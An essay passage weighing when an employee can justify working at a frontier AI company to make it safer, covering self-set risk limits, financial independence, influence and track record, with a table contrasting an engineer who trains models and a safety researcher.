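An employee who joins or stays to make a project safer should set limits in advance on the risk she will accept. She cannot simply rely on her company's limits, because the company can change them. International Business Times UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a voluntary pledge to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Without limits of her own, she may get used to the danger. If she starts at a 5% risk and accepts one more percentage point with each new model, she will be accepting 11% after six models, and no decision will have felt very different from the last.

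Useful limits are hard to write. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, but he does not specify what would show that it should. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Most real cases will probably be unclear, so a better limit would be one an employee can check for herself, such as the company starting to train a model before the safety tests on the last one are finished, or a manager telling her to soften a finding.

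A participant can act on those limits if she is free to speak and does not depend on the salary. If she has a mortgage that only an AI company's pay could cover, she will be tempted to decide that the company has not quite crossed a limit.

The fourth condition is real influence, which a job title does not guarantee. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (October 2026) reported that researchers wanted a bigger say on safety and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns. The campaigns suggest that these employees lacked the influence they wanted.

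The last condition is that the person has a record of using their influence to make the project safer. The first draft of OpenAI's safety policy did not say whether the company would release a model that it had rated a critical danger. Several employees argued that OpenAI should promise not to unless it could first reduce the danger, and it did. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026, could cite defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*.

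Both records are good evidence of influence at the time, but that influence may not last. Many or all of the OpenAI employees who spoke up have since left. Sharma resigned too, and heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* reports that he wrote of feeling pressure inside Anthropic to set aside what really matters. The size of the concessions also matters. Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would greatly harm its business, so an employee who has won only small concessions should not assume that she could win a large one.

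### An engineer and a safety researcher

The conditions require different things of someone who trains models and someone who studies their dangers.

| Condition | Engineer who trains models | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Names the training runs she would refuse to work on | Names the findings that would make her leave if the company ignored them |
| Freedom to speak | Can say publicly that the work is going too fast | Can publish results that embarrass the company |
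| No dependence on the salary | Could afford to refuse a task and lose her job | Could also afford a fall in the shares if she reports a danger |
| Real influence | Can delay a run, alone or with colleagues | Can make managers answer her findings before training continues |
| A record of using it | Has refused or delayed work | Has changed a decision at some cost to the company |

Joining or staying is harder to justify for an engineer like Coxon, who was "building the brain", a former colleague told Hindustan Times. If such an engineer believes that the next model is unjustifiably dangerous, doing her job well adds to the danger, and she would need more influence than most junior engineers have to make up for it. Meeting the first three conditions would make her better prepared to leave, but it would not make her daily work safer.

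An engineer may still have good reason to stay for a while. Companies need engineers to train models, so a group of engineers who threaten to stop can put more pressure on a chief executive than a safety team can. An engineer who stays for two months to collect signatures for a conditional pledge, and does as little as possible to advance the dangerous model, is probably holding the project back, but this is probably no longer true if she is still collecting signatures two years later. She could also ask to move to other work at the same company.

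The safety researcher's ordinary work adds less to the danger, so she needs less influence to justify staying. If she finds faults that the company then has to fix, or publishes results that help outsiders judge its models, her leaving could make everyone less safe. But she has less power to stop a project by refusing to work on it, because the company can often train the next model without her. Threatening to resign would do little to restrain the company unless it needs her approval to proceed or her departure would alarm the public.

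Her advantage disappears if nobody acts on what she finds and she cannot publish it. She may then do little except make the company look careful, and if her methods also help it sell its models sooner, she may add to the danger as much as some of the engineers do. She could take the same skills elsewhere. Joe Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, left in late August 2026 for the evaluator METR. An outside evaluator usually sees less of a model than the company's own staff do, but she does not have to worry about how her report will affect the value of her shares.
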